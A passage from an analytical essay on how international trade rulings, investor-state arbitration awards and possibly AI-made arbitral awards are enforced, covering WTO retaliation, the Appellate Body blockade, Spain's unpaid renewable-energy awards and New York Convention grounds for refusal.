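Winners ask to retaliate much more often when the loser is the United States. Of the 38 requests that Reich counted, 26 were against the United States. About 35% of the governments that won a case against the United States made a request, compared with about 10% of those that won against anyone else. Industries in the losing country can also affect compliance. Spilker (2012) points out that an industry that couldn't prevent a complaint can still persuade its government to take longer to comply, which keeps the industry protected for longer.

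Compliance also seems to depend on the winner's power. Bown (2004) found that accused governments opened their markets more readily when the complainant could hurt them by retaliating. This may discourage poor countries from bringing cases. Reich found that the least developed members made up 22% of the membership but made only one request for talks, or 0.17% of the total. That request came from Bangladesh and concerned Indian duties on batteries. India dropped the duties without a panel ruling, so a weak complainant can sometimes succeed. But the compliance rates come mostly from cases brought by countries rich enough to retaliate, so they may overstate how much compliance other winners could expect.

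### What winners do with the permission

By June 2022 the WTO had authorised retaliation in 16 disputes. Vidigal says that the winners did not retaliate in more than 70% of them, but the accompanying table shows that they retaliated in six and did not in the other ten, or about 63%.

| What followed | Disputes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Loser complied before any retaliation | US meat labels, US tuna labels, a US anti-dumping law of 1916 | 3 |
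| Loser complied after retaliation began | US tax breaks for exporters, US payments to firms from anti-dumping duties, EU banana rules | 3 |
| The two sides settled without compliance | US cotton subsidies, EU ban on hormone-treated beef | 2 |
| Both sides won permission, and neither used it | Brazilian and Canadian aircraft subsidies | 2 |
| Both sides won permission, and both used it | EU and US aircraft subsidies | 2 |
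| Permission came during a wider tariff war | Two Chinese cases against US duties | 2 |
| Loser complied in part | US duties on Korean washing machines | 1 |
| Loser changed nothing | US gambling rules | 1 |

Winners hesitate to retaliate because a tariff makes their own imports more expensive. Those that do retaliate tend to put very high tariffs on a few products from politically powerful industries, so that these industries will press the losing government to comply. Vidigal argues that retaliation works best as a threat, because a government that lets it begin has already decided to bear the cost. The table doesn't confirm this, since as many losers complied after retaliation as before it. But threats that worked early wouldn't appear in the table, and most losers comply long before anyone asks for permission to retaliate.

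Permission to retaliate has little value when countries are already imposing tariffs without it, as the two Chinese cases show. In 2019 an arbitrator allowed China to retaliate against about $3.6 billion of American trade a year. By then the two countries had put tariffs on hundreds of billions of dollars of each other's goods without asking the WTO.

### Cotton and gambling

Brazil complained about American cotton subsidies in 2002 and won. The United States made some changes, but a compliance panel found them insufficient, and in August 2009 arbitrators capped Brazil's retaliation. The cap was $147.3 million a year for one group of subsidies, plus an amount for export credit guarantees that varied by year and was $147.4 million for 2006. Brazil put its total for 2010 at about $829 million. It published a list of about 100 American products that would face higher tariffs and prepared to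 suspend some American patents and copyrights.

The tariffs never took effect. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while the two governments looked for a permanent solution. It continued to support its own cotton growers during those years. It stopped paying into the fund in 2013, and in 2014 the two governments settled the case for a final $300 million.

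In the compliance condition, c was high because American farm subsidies have determined defenders in Congress. But the expected sanction, qS, was high too. Brazil was a large market, and its list made retaliation look likely. The list also threatened exporters and patent holders who had no stake in cotton and good reason to lobby for a deal. The condition assumes that the loser must either comply or defy, but the United States found a third option, paying Brazil, that was less burdensome than either. Brazil had little to gain from tariffs that would have raised its own prices, so it had reason to accept a payment well below the harm it could have done. The payments did not end the subsidies, so poorer cotton exporters in West Africa, which could not have made a comparable threat, still had to compete with subsidised American cotton.

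Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, complained in 2003 that American law kept its online gambling companies out of the United States. It won, and won again before a compliance panel. It then asked for permission to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, while the United States put the harm at $500,000. In December 2007 arbitrators capped retaliation at $21 million a year, an amount the American economy then produced in less than a minute. They set the cap that low largely because they assumed the United States could have complied by opening only its market for online bets on horse races.

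Here qS was close to zero. Antigua buys many of its goods from the United States, so tariffs would have hurt its own shoppers and barely affected American exporters. The arbitrators therefore allowed it to suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property rights. Antigua considered opening a website that would sell American films and music without paying the owners, but never did. Even if retaliation had been certain, $21 million a year could hardly have persuaded Congress to change the gambling laws. The United States trades little with Antigua, and other countries did not punish it for defying the ruling, so it also had little future cooperation to lose (B in the condition). Vidigal's review found that the United States had changed nothing and Antigua had not retaliated.

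The WTO gave both winners much the same legal victory, but what each could get from it depended on its own economy. Antigua's case also shows that cross-retaliation is hard to use in practice, even though it should help small countries because a patent or film can be worth far more than their imports.

### Appeals into the void

The Dispute Settlement Body adopts a ruling unless every member objects, but a single objection can block the appointment of an appeal judge. The United States began using this rule to block appointments in 2017, and on 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body no longer had the three members it needed to hear a case. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* records that the Trump administration began the blockade and the Biden administration continued it. The United States says that the judges missed their deadlines,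 treated their own earlier rulings as binding precedent and created obligations that members had never accepted. The cotton case is one of its grievances, according to RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*.

A member that loses a panel ruling can now block it by appealing to a court with no judges. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. The appeal stays pending indefinitely, and members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. Without adoption, the loser gets no deadline for complying, and the winner can't ask for permission to retaliate.

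METI's *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body* counts 26 such appeals between December 2019 and March 2025, two of which the parties later resolved. Seven older appeals were also stuck. At least two more disputes have followed, bringing the total since December 2019 to at least 28. The EU appealed into the void in November 2025 after losing a case about duties on Indonesian steel. Naidu's *Into the Void* (2026) describes how the United States did the same in early 2026, after a panel ruled on 30 January that some tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act broke WTO rules.

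The EU's appeal is the more surprising of the two, because the EU has led the effort to restore a working appeals system. It explained that Indonesia had itself appealed an earlier case to the defunct appeals body and had refused offers of a substitute appeals process. A government has less reason to accept rulings against it when the other side can escape the ones it loses.

Governments have also used the system less. By METI's count, requests for talks fell from 105 in the five years before the breakdown to 38 in the five years after it, and disputes in which members adopted a panel report fell from 44 to 13. In some of those 13, the loser let the ruling take effect even though it could have blocked it. Settlements and withdrawals rose from 11 to 20, perhaps because winners had learned to accept whatever terms they could get.

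The substitute the EU offered Indonesia is the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which the EU and other WTO members set up in April 2020. Participants promise that, for as long as the Appellate Body can't hear appeals, they will send those in disputes between them to arbitrators. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants as of March 2026, including the EU, China, Japan, Brazil, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. Counting the EU's member states separately, the arrangement covers 61 WTO members and 60% of world trade, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026). The United States, India and Indonesia have not joined.

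By March 2025 the parties to 13 disputes had agreed to use the MPIA or similar procedures, but only two of those disputes had led to an appeal award. In one, arbitrators ruled in December 2022 on Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. In February 2026 the EU thanked Colombia for its efforts to comply but said the matter was not yet resolved. The MPIA can stop a losing government from blocking a ruling, but that government can still delay complying. It also binds only governments that have agreed not to block rulings, and these are probably the governments least inclined to do so.

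On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed filling the Appellate Body's vacancies for the 102nd time, and the United States refused again, according to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the same meeting, Brazil requested a panel on new American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods. The United States objected, as it may do once. If Brazil gets its panel and wins, the United States can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. Two of Japan's cases against India are still waiting for the Appellate Body, according to METI (2026).

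### What an AI panel could change

Although an AI would not retire or need reappointing every few years, someone would have to pay for its computers, approve new versions and renew the contract with its developer. If any of these decisions needed every member's agreement, one powerful member could stop the system, as the United States stopped the Appellate Body. The founders would do better to reverse the default, so that the current version kept working until the members agreed to replace it, and a ruling became final if nobody heard an appeal within, say, 90 days. WTO members discussed a similar idea, making panel reports final, at a meeting in October 2026.

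Such rules would prevent a quiet blockade, but an unhappy member could still leave. Kucik noted that the United States was threatening to quit the WTO after years of frustration with its rulings. An AI that decided every appeal on time would resolve the American complaint about missed deadlines, but not the complaint that the judges invented obligations. Any losing party can make that second complaint about any judge that interprets an unclear treaty.

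The AI could produce findings much faster. WTO disputes suit a machine because they depend largely on documents, such as laws, tariff schedules and trade statistics. If it cut the steel dispute from five years to two, A would gain only 80 from its illegal tax before retaliation began, instead of 200. That would make delay less profitable and complaints more worthwhile. But some of the delay comes from legislatures, which need time to pass laws, and some from the parties. China and Türkiye, for example, have repeatedly asked the WTO to put off adopting a July 2026 panel report on Turkish measures against Chinese vehicles, because they are still looking for a solution.

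An AI could also calculate the cap under different assumptions within hours. Antigua's claim was almost 7,000 times the American estimate, mainly because the two sides disagreed about what the United States would have had to do to comply. An AI could calculate one cap assuming the United States had to open its whole gambling market and another assuming it had to open only betting on horse races, but somebody would still have to decide which assumption was right. The treaty could also require the AI to base the cap on the loser's gain. In the steel example, this would raise the cap from 25 to 40, enough to remove A's profit if B could use the full amount.

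No arbitrator can give the winner the means to retaliate. The United States could still have ignored a faster, fairer and more accurate ruling in Antigua's favor. Similarly, a treaty on AI might let the winner withhold advanced chips from the loser, but that threat would be serious only from a country that makes them. The other members could agree in advance to retaliate on a small winner's behalf but, as with Garay and colleagues' proposal for the World Court, each might leave the job to the others.

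## Seizing the loser's property: investment awards

Unlike winners at the World Court and the WTO, a foreign investor that wins a case against a government can ask courts in other countries to seize the government's property to pay the debt. The investor can't raise tariffs, as a government can.

Investor–state arbitration is based on treaties in which a state promises to treat foreign investors fairly and to let them take complaints to arbitrators. If the state takes over an investor's mine or cancels its licence, the investor can claim compensation without help from its own government. In *Compliance with ISDS Awards*, Chernykh, Langford and colleagues (2022) put the average award over the ten years to 2021 at $482 million, or $218 million without three enormous awards over the Russian oil company Yukos.

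### From an award to money

Most of these cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which belongs to the World Bank group and had 158 member states at the end of 2023. A government that loses there can't appeal, but it can ask a new committee to annul the award on narrow grounds, such as corruption or the arbitrators manifestly exceeding their powers. In cases outside ICSID, the loser can ask a national court to set the award aside.

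Strain, Lie and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance politics and international investment disputes*, found that one side, nearly always the state, tried to cancel the award in 68% of disputes. Only 12% of annulment requests and 21% of set-aside requests succeeded even in part. But even a failed request can delay payment, because the committee may suspend the duty to pay while it decides.

The investor's next step is recognition, in which a foreign court accepts the award as binding. Under the ICSID Convention, every member state must enforce the money part of an award as if it were a final judgment of its own courts. The investor only has to present a certified copy. The court checks that the copy is genuine and may not reconsider the case. ICSID (2024) recounts that the drafters considered letting courts refuse awards that offended public policy, but voted against it. To reassure the governments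 that had wanted this exception, they limited enforcement to money. Awards from outside ICSID usually fall under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that lets courts refuse enforcement on public policy and a few other grounds.

ICSID examined 124 published court decisions from 21 jurisdictions and found that an overwhelming majority recognised and enforced its awards, as the ICSID Convention requires. Investors went to American courts most often.

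Once an award is recognized, the investor still has to find property to seize. Most state property is protected from seizure by foreign courts under immunity from execution, and the convention lets each country apply its own rules on this immunity. Some countries protect everything a foreign state owns. Others let creditors take property that the state uses for business, such as a commercial building it rents out, but protect its embassies, its warships and usually its central bank's reserves. Property owned by state companies is also hard to reach, because the law often treats it as separate from the state's. One investor nevertheless succeeded in New York against assets of Zimbabwe's agricultural development bank.

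An award can therefore be valid in 158 countries but impossible to collect in any of them. Even then, the state still owes the money. In 1988 an ICSID committee told Guinea that immunity might protect its property from seizure but did not excuse it from paying.

A winner who tires of searching for the loser's property can sell the award, often to an investment fund. In 2012 an American court confirmed that a fund that had bought an award against Argentina could ask a court to recognise the award. Strain and colleagues point out that a buyer may not want what the original investor wanted. A mining company might accept a new licence instead of cash, but a fund has no use for one, so a sale can rule out some of the easiest settlements.

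### Egypt's gas and a $2 billion award

The case of Unión Fenosa Gas, a Spanish company, illustrates these steps. Its plant in Egypt, which liquefied natural gas for export, stopped receiving gas. In August 2018 ICSID arbitrators found that Egypt had broken its investment treaty with Spain and ordered it to pay the company $2.01 billion.

Egypt asked an ICSID committee to annul the award, while the company began proceedings to have it recognized and enforced in the United States, Britain, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the British Virgin Islands. The company also asked a New York court for subpoenas against Bank of New York Mellon and a large securities depository, which might have helped it trace Egyptian money, but it did not try to seize any particular property. In January 2020 the committee ended the suspension of enforcement.

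The two sides reached a settlement the next month. The timing suggests that the threat of enforcement helped, though they may have been close to a deal already. Under the settlement, the plant would restart, and the company's owners would restructure the company and redistribute its shares. The pandemic then made it impossible to meet the conditions in time, and the deal collapsed in April. In June an American court paused the case there until the annulment committee decided. The parties revived the settlement in December, completed it in March 2021 and dropped their remaining cases.

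Egypt never paid the company directly under the award, and no court seized anything. Both sides preferred the settlement to continuing the fight, so it would be odd to call this defiance. Strain and colleagues therefore record whether a dispute was "resolved" separately from whether the state paid. A dispute counts as resolved if the state paid, the parties settled, a committee or court cancelled the award, or the arbitrators found a breach but awarded no compensation.

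### Why the parties bargain after the ruling

An award gives both sides a figure to bargain around. Suppose a state owes 100, and both sides see a 40% chance that the investor will eventually seize the full amount. The investor would spend 10 on lawyers, so continuing is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to it. The state would spend 8 on its defence, so it expects to lose 40 + 8 = 48 if the investor continues. Both therefore do better by settling for an amount between 30 and 48. If a court in Washington then recognises the award and the chance of seizure rises to 70%, that range moves to between 60 and 78 before anything has been seized.

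The discounts that winners accept when they settle vary widely. Mongolia settled an $80 million award to Khan Resources, a mining company, for $10 million less. Pakistan owed $845 million to Karkey, a Turkish company, and settled without paying any of it. That deal included the release of ships that Pakistan had detained and an end to other lawsuits. A settlement does not guarantee payment. Venezuela paid more than $250 million under a settlement with Gold Reserve, another mining company, then fell $930 million behind.

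States can often offer something that costs them less than it is worth to the investor. For example, Egypt could supply gas to an idle plant far more easily than it could find $2 billion. So an arbitrator who awards only money may still bring about a settlement that reopens a factory or frees a ship.

### How often investors get paid

ICSID studied the damages awards that its arbitrators made up to the end of 2021 and had information on 151 of them. In 100 cases the loser paid voluntarily or the parties settled. In another eight the investor collected through enforcement, and in three enforcement failed. The remaining 40 had no known result, mostly because enforcement was still under way.

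Strain and colleagues started with 1,271 publicly known disputes up to the end of 2020. Arbitrators had decided 595 of them and found a breach in 260. The researchers excluded 24 of these because the arbitrators had awarded no compensation or had not finished the case. Of the other 236, they found evidence of full or partial payment in 101 and a clear refusal to pay in ten. A committee or court had cancelled 17 awards entirely. For the remaining 108, the researchers could not tell from public sources whether the state had paid.

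The table shows how much the rate depends on which awards one leaves out.

| Source | What counts as success | What the rate leaves out | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICSID | Voluntary payment or settlement | Nothing | 100 of 151 | 66% |
| ICSID | The same, plus successful enforcement | Nothing | 108 of 151 | 72% |
| ICSID | Voluntary payment or settlement | Awards with no known result | 100 of 111 | 90% |
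| ICSID | The same, plus successful enforcement | Awards with no known result | 108 of 111 | 97% |
| Strain and colleagues | Evidence of payment | Nothing | 101 of 236 | 43% |
| Strain and colleagues | Evidence of payment | Cancelled awards | 101 of 219 | 46% |
| Strain and colleagues | Evidence of payment | Cancelled and unknown awards | 101 of 111 | 91% |

The Oslo group's compliance rate of 43% rises to 91%, close to ICSID's 90%, if one leaves out cancelled and unknown awards. Leaving out cancelled awards is reasonable, because the state no longer owes anything. Leaving out pending and unknown cases is much harder to justify, because a state that resists can remain "pending" for ten years, while one that pays promptly soon has a known result. Chernykh and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Gaillard and Penusliski, of 170 awards against the 32 most-sued states. The states had paid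 85, annulment was pending in 34, and payment was unknown in 51. Leaving out the last two groups would give a compliance rate of 100%.

A range is safer than a single figure. In ICSID's data, the success rate is 72% if none of the 40 uncertain awards ever leads to payment and 98% if all of them do. The same calculation on the Oslo figures, without the cancelled awards, gives a range of 46% to 95%. ICSID's range is narrower because it asked winning parties what had happened when public sources didn't show the outcome. The Oslo researchers deliberately used only public information for these figures. An award with no public record of payment may still have been paid, since governments differ in what they publish. Mexico, for example, lists its payments to investors on a government website, and Canada does not.

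Other differences also make the ICSID figures look better. ICSID counts a settlement on any terms as a success if the investor was satisfied, whereas the Oslo payment figure counts only cases with evidence that the investor received compensation. ICSID also studied only its own awards, and Strain and colleagues found notably less evidence of payment for awards made elsewhere. On their broader measure, 61% of disputes had been resolved by the end of 2022, 31% had not, and 8% were still under appeal. ICSID has an interest in showing that its system works, but its raw figures are consistent with the Oslo ones. Most investors who win probably get money or a deal they can accept.

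Investors who win awards against states are seldom paid quickly. Chernykh and colleagues found that states rarely complied unless someone had first begun proceedings to cancel or enforce the award. ICSID counts a payment as voluntary even if the state first tried to annul the award or the investor had already gone to court, so a state that paid "voluntarily" may have resisted for years, though the investor did not have to seize the money.

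### Which debts go unpaid

Whether losers pay depends partly on the size of the award. Strain and colleagues found that losers rarely failed to pay awards below $100 million, but failed to pay half of those above $1 billion. Very small awards can also go unpaid. ICSID looked at 80 awards that covered only legal costs, more than a third of them below $1 million. Losers voluntarily paid or settled 36% of the 80, and in 30% of cases the winner did not pursue enforcement, sometimes because it would have cost too much. Some of the losers were investors, who may have had no money left.

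The differences between states are even larger. The Oslo researchers found evidence that Argentina had paid 83% of the awards it owed, compared with 12% for Venezuela and 5% for Spain. Each state had lost at least 17 cases, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to small samples. Wealth does not explain them, because Spain is much richer than Argentina.

Argentina had also resisted at first. Daniel Peat, whose work Chernykh and colleagues summarise, studied five awards against it from 2005 to 2008 and concluded that enforcement mechanisms had played only a minimal role in its decisions. Legislative and public opinion mattered, as did Argentina's access to bond markets and development bank loans. The United States also suspended Argentina's trade preferences after it failed to pay. The sanction S in the compliance condition was therefore mostly the loss of credit and trade, and only a small part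 of it was the value of seizable property.

Nikos Lavranos, an arbitration specialist, has published yearly reports that count unpaid awards against the states that lose most often. In September 2026, *Vergüenza internacional* (Sánchez de la Cruz, 2026) ranked Spain first in the world with 25 unpaid awards, ahead of Venezuela and Russia. Such a ranking shows where creditors are waiting, but not how often each state pays. A state that lost 100 cases and paid 80 would have 20 unpaid awards and rank above one that lost ten and paid none.

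### Spain and the conflict with EU law

Spain is the best test of whether seizure works against a rich country that usually obeys courts. It attracted investors to wind and solar power with generous subsidies, then cut them in 2013 and 2014. Dozens of investors brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, and many won.

Most of these investors came from other EU countries, so Spain can argue that paying them would break EU law. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the treaty's arbitration clause does not cover disputes between an EU state and an investor from another EU state. The European Commission also regards such compensation as state aid, a subsidy that EU governments may not pay without its approval. Investors reply that the ICSID Convention requires Spain to comply with awards and makes no exception for EU members.

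This conflict increases the loss that investors must threaten to make Spain pay. If an award costs Spain 100 and paying it would also bring an expected EU penalty of 30, they must threaten a loss of at least 130. Refusing to pay also hurts Spain's reputation less than it hurts Venezuela's, because Spain can tell other governments that it is obeying a different court.

The same problem had already arisen in an older case against Romania. In 2013 ICSID arbitrators ordered Romania to compensate two Swedish brothers, Ioan and Viorel Micula, and their companies for withdrawing investment incentives. The European Commission forbade Romania to pay. The brothers tried to enforce the award in several countries, and the courts there reached very different decisions.

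| Country | Year | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2019 | Refused to enforce while the Commission's ban was in force |
| Belgium | 2019 | Postponed its decision to avoid contradicting the EU's courts |
| Romania | 2019 | Enforced the award against its own government |
| Britain | 2020 | Held that EU law did not override its duties under the ICSID Convention |
| United States | 2020 and 2024 | Confirmed enforcement |
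| Luxembourg | 2022 | Refused, because EU law had made Romania's consent to arbitration void of purpose |

The courts disagreed about which treaty took precedence, not about whether the award was genuine or the arbitrators had judged well. Better reasoning by the arbitrators would not have changed the outcome in Sweden or Luxembourg.

Spain's creditors have likewise done better outside the EU. In April 2023, the High Court of Australia held that Spain's immunity protected its property from execution but did not stop a court from recognising an award to Antin, an infrastructure investor. The next month, England's High Court refused to cancel its own recognition of the same award. In April 2024, Switzerland's highest court declined to give the EU court's 2021 ruling any particular weight. It suggested that a court set up by a group of states might be tempted to put that group's law first.

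### Where Spain's creditors stand in late 2026

The largest recent change came in the United States, where the Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal on 29 June 2026, according to Law360's *Justices Decline Spain, Russia Sovereign Immunity Cases*. That left in force a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington that had opened the way to enforcing more than $400 million in awards. According to El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026), American courts had issued 13 judgments against Spain by early October. The four newest added more than €98.1 million to the debt.

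That month Spain also lost in Singapore, where a court rejected its challenge to a €291 million award to NextEra, an American energy company. Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026) reported the affected companies' count of 27 unpaid awards, worth about €1.75 billion in total before additional charges. El Español's *EEUU embarga a España* (2026) put the whole debt at €2.3 billion. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2% of Spain's annual GDP, so Spain could easily pay.

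But the creditors have had trouble collecting on their judgments. Blasket, an American fund pursuing several of the awards, had obtained permission in Belgium to seize Spanish assets. In October a Belgian court annulled that permission and held that enforcing the awards was illegal, according to Europa Press' *Justicia belga anula embargo de Blasket contra España* (2026). Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026) reported that Spain recovered €75.7 million as a result. Spain probably has more property in the EU than anywhere else abroad, but courts there are the least willing to let creditors take it.

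Economía Digital's *Los acreedores de laudos renovables registran una sentencia contra España* (2026) described how creditors registered an American judgment in June in the places where Spain's football team would play its World Cup matches. They probably wanted publicity as much as property. A debtor that fears embarrassment may settle before its creditors find assets to seize, but Spain has not settled. Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases* reported in August that Spain would keep fighting in the American courts, using points that the Trump administration had raised.

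Delay may cost Spain very little. Unpaid awards usually accrue interest, but if the rate is close to what Spain pays on its bonds, delaying payment costs about the same as borrowing the money. Legal fees are small next to a debt of €2 billion. Delay also gives creditors time to give up, accept a discount or sell their awards.

EU law can't fully explain Spain's refusal to pay. In September a judge in Washington ordered Spain to pay Blasket more than €106 million in a dispute that a Japanese company had started, according to Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*. The EU court's objection to arbitration between EU states and EU investors does not apply to a Japanese company, though the rules on state aid still might. Sánchez de la Cruz (2026) argues in *La UE tumba la excusa de Sánchez para seguir impagando los laudos* that an opinion given in November by an adviser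 to the EU's Court of Justice demolishes Spain's main argument for not paying. Sánchez de la Cruz is a harsh critic of the government, however, and the court does not have to follow its adviser. If it does, Spain's response will show whether EU law was its real reason for refusing.

### What seizure cannot reach

Foreign courts can enforce only the money part of an ICSID award. Aron Broches, who chaired the drafting of the convention, told the delegates that arbitrators might order a state to do something, but that courts could enforce only damages if it refused. Arbitrators rarely give such orders, and only 19 of the 260 findings of breach that Strain and colleagues coded came with a remedy other than damages. If an arbitrator ordered a government to withdraw its army from a border town or shut down a computing project, a foreign court could not carry out the order.

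The arbitrator could instead order the loser to pay a sum such as $50 billion if it continued the project. But creditors can seize only the property they can find. Suppose a government values the project at $100 billion and has $5 billion of commercial property in countries whose courts accept the award. Even if creditors seized all of it, the government would lose $5 billion by continuing, compared with $100 billion by stopping. It could also bring some of the property home before the ruling. A treaty could prevent this by making each government deposit assets in advance, though the deposit would have to be very large to deter disobedience.

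A private AI developer's property would be much easier to seize than a state's. The developer has no state immunity, and it may have data centres, bank accounts and paying customers in many countries. A money award against it could threaten most of what it owns, unless its own government protected it.

In either case, courts have to accept the award before a creditor can seize property. Most of Spain's creditors are still waiting for their money, even though they have awards from human arbitrators, the backing of a treaty with 158 member states, and judgments from several of the world's most respected courts. A creditor with an AI's award would also have to persuade those courts that the AI's decision counts as an award.

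## Whether courts would enforce an award made by an AI

A company that wins an arbitration but can't get the loser to pay usually turns to the New York Convention, a treaty with more than 170 member countries. A judge in a member country can't review whether the arbitrator decided correctly, and must enforce the award unless the loser proves one of five defects, such as an invalid agreement to arbitrate, or enforcement would conflict with the country's public policy or its rules on which disputes can be arbitrated. Even then, under the treaty's wording, the court "may" refuse but doesn't have to.

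According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Can AI-Assisted Arbitral Awards Survive Enforcement Under the New York Convention?*, no court appears to have been asked to enforce an award that an AI helped to write. The best guides so far are the text of the New York Convention, national arbitration laws and a few disputes about human arbitrators who used AI.

### Is a machine's decision an award?

The New York Convention does not define "arbitrator". Article I(2) says that awards include those "made by arbitrators appointed for each case" and those made by permanent arbitral bodies. Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) warns that the losing party could argue that no arbitrator made the award. That argument is weaker if a human signs an award drafted by an AI than if the AI makes the award without a human signature, though the law firm doubts that signing removes the risk altogether.

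Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Debate* put the question to three specialists. Federico Ast, who founded the online dispute-resolution company Kleros, and Pietro Ortolani, a law professor at Radboud University, both observed that the treaty never says an arbitrator must be human. Ast suggested that in the 1950s this requirement may have seemed too obvious to state. Ortolani added that some countries let companies serve as arbitrators, so no worldwide principle limits the role to humans. But companies, unlike AIs, are legal persons. Ortolani also thought AI was still far from being able to replace a human arbitrator in a complex dispute. Better models may soon remove that doubt, but they would not give an AI legal personality.

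Sophie Nappert, an independent arbitrator, disagreed with the textual reading. She argued that people want to be ruled thoughtfully rather than mechanically, so the Convention may assume a human element in every award. She also questioned whether a machine that may not know anything can give legal reasons. Ast replied that a court should judge the reasoning, regardless of its source. A ban on machine authorship would also be hard to apply, because every word processor now offers AI drafting.

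In *What is an Arbitration?*, Varesis summarised the fullest case for AI arbitrators, which he had made in an essay with the Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmüller. They argue that nothing in the concept of arbitration requires human control or even human input. Once an AI can do everything an arbitrator does, they say, the law should let it arbitrate, and the Convention can accommodate this without amendment. They expect countries to compete for this business by relaxing their arbitration laws.

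Eidenmüller and Varesis's argument fits the purpose of the New York Convention, which is meant to help parties enforce private decisions across borders. But the Convention often refers the enforcing court to national law, and many countries have not yet relaxed their laws as the two scholars hope.

If a court decided that an AI's ruling was not an award, the winner might still have a contract claim. Businesses often agree to accept an accountant's valuation of a company's shares, and courts generally hold them to it. Two companies could likewise promise to pay whatever an AI decided. The winner would then have to sue for breach of contract and could not rely on the Convention abroad, and the loser could raise any ordinary defence to a contract claim.

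### The law of the seat

Every arbitration has a seat, the country whose arbitration law governs it and whose courts can set the award aside. The parties usually choose the seat in their contract, and they need no other connection to that country.

Some seats require a human arbitrator. Ortolani cites Article 1023 of the Dutch Arbitration Act, under which a court could set aside a machine's decision or treat it as if it did not exist. Article 1450 of France's Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator. If the contract names a company, it may organise the arbitration but not decide it. Article 1450 covers domestic arbitration, and the code does not list it among the domestic rules that also apply to international cases. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) explains that a French court could still annul an international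 award under Article 1520 if an AI had in effect replaced the arbitrator.

Other laws don't expressly require a human but seem to assume one. Under England's Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitrator's authority is personal and ends when the arbitrator dies. The UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template that many countries have adopted, provides that nationality does not disqualify a "person" from serving. The losing party could argue that such wording excludes machines, though the winner could reply that the drafters hadn't considered them.

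Suppose two companies agree that an AI will arbitrate their dispute, with Amsterdam as the seat, and the loser keeps its money in Singapore. A Singapore court would check whether the tribunal was the one they had agreed on, and would turn to Dutch law only if their agreement didn't settle the point. Since they had agreed on the AI, the court would find no defect in the choice of tribunal. But the loser could ask a Dutch court to set the award aside because no human had made it. If the Dutch court did so, the New York Convention would let the Singapore court refuse to enforce the award.

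Choosing a seat of arbitration whose law does not require a human arbitrator would prevent the award from being annulled there on that ground. That choice would not help if the loser's only assets were in a country whose judges considered a human decision-maker essential. Annulment at the seat does not always prevent enforcement elsewhere, since French courts have enforced awards that foreign courts had annulled.

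### The grounds for refusal

The same ground can threaten an AI-drafted award more than an AI-made one, or the reverse.

| Ground in the Convention | AI-drafted award | AI-made award |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid agreement to arbitrate | Low risk if the clause is otherwise sound | Depends on clear consent to a machine and on the law governing the clause |
| Party unable to present its case | Serious if the AI added material the parties never saw | The same, with no human to notice it |
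| Award goes beyond the questions submitted | Low | Low if the questions are clear |
| Tribunal or procedure not as agreed | High if the arbitrator secretly left the decision to AI | Low if the contract names the AI and the version used |
| Award set aside at the seat | Depends on how the seat regulates AI assistance | High where the seat requires a human |
| Public policy | Low if the human really decides | Hard to predict |

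An agreement to arbitrate must be valid under the law the parties chose for it or, if they chose none, the law of the seat. An ordinary clause that calls for "a neutral arbitrator" is poor evidence that the parties agreed to an AI arbitrator. An advance waiver of objections, like Fortuna's, may not help much, because if a party never validly accepted the contract, the same objection applies to the waiver in it.

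Courts can also refuse to enforce an award if a party could not present its case. Judges have mostly used this ground when a party received no proper notice or hearing, but it can also cover decisions based on arguments that neither side had a chance to answer. Kluwer Arbitration Blog points out that an AI can add such arguments, and that the loser may struggle to prove where they came from. The American Arbitration Association doesn't show parties the AI's later analysis, but a system could easily send both sides its full draft and give them a week to reply, which would largely remove this objection.

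Excess of mandate is a narrow ground that concerns which questions the tribunal answered. If the parties ask only whether a builder finished late, and the AI also awards damages for a leaking roof, a court can refuse to enforce the roof award and still enforce the rest. Akin also expects losers to claim that an arbitrator exceeded its powers by using AI, but under the Convention that complaint fits better with the rule that the tribunal and its procedure must match the parties' agreement.

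An award made openly by an AI may be safer under that rule than one drafted by an AI and signed by a human arbitrator, because only in the first case did the parties get the decision-maker they chose. If the contract named a particular version of the AI, the loser could still argue that an unannounced update meant a different tribunal had judged the case, and could cite the Wolters Kluwer comparison to show that versions of one model can disagree. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, most courts require a substantial defect or a link between the defect and the result.

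Public policy is the hardest ground for refusing enforcement to predict, because each country applies its own and the court can raise it even if the loser doesn't. In the Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate, Nappert said that the parties' consent could override the grounds that protect the parties but could not override public policy. Ast would respect an informed agreement between sophisticated parties and intervene only where someone couldn't understand what they were accepting.

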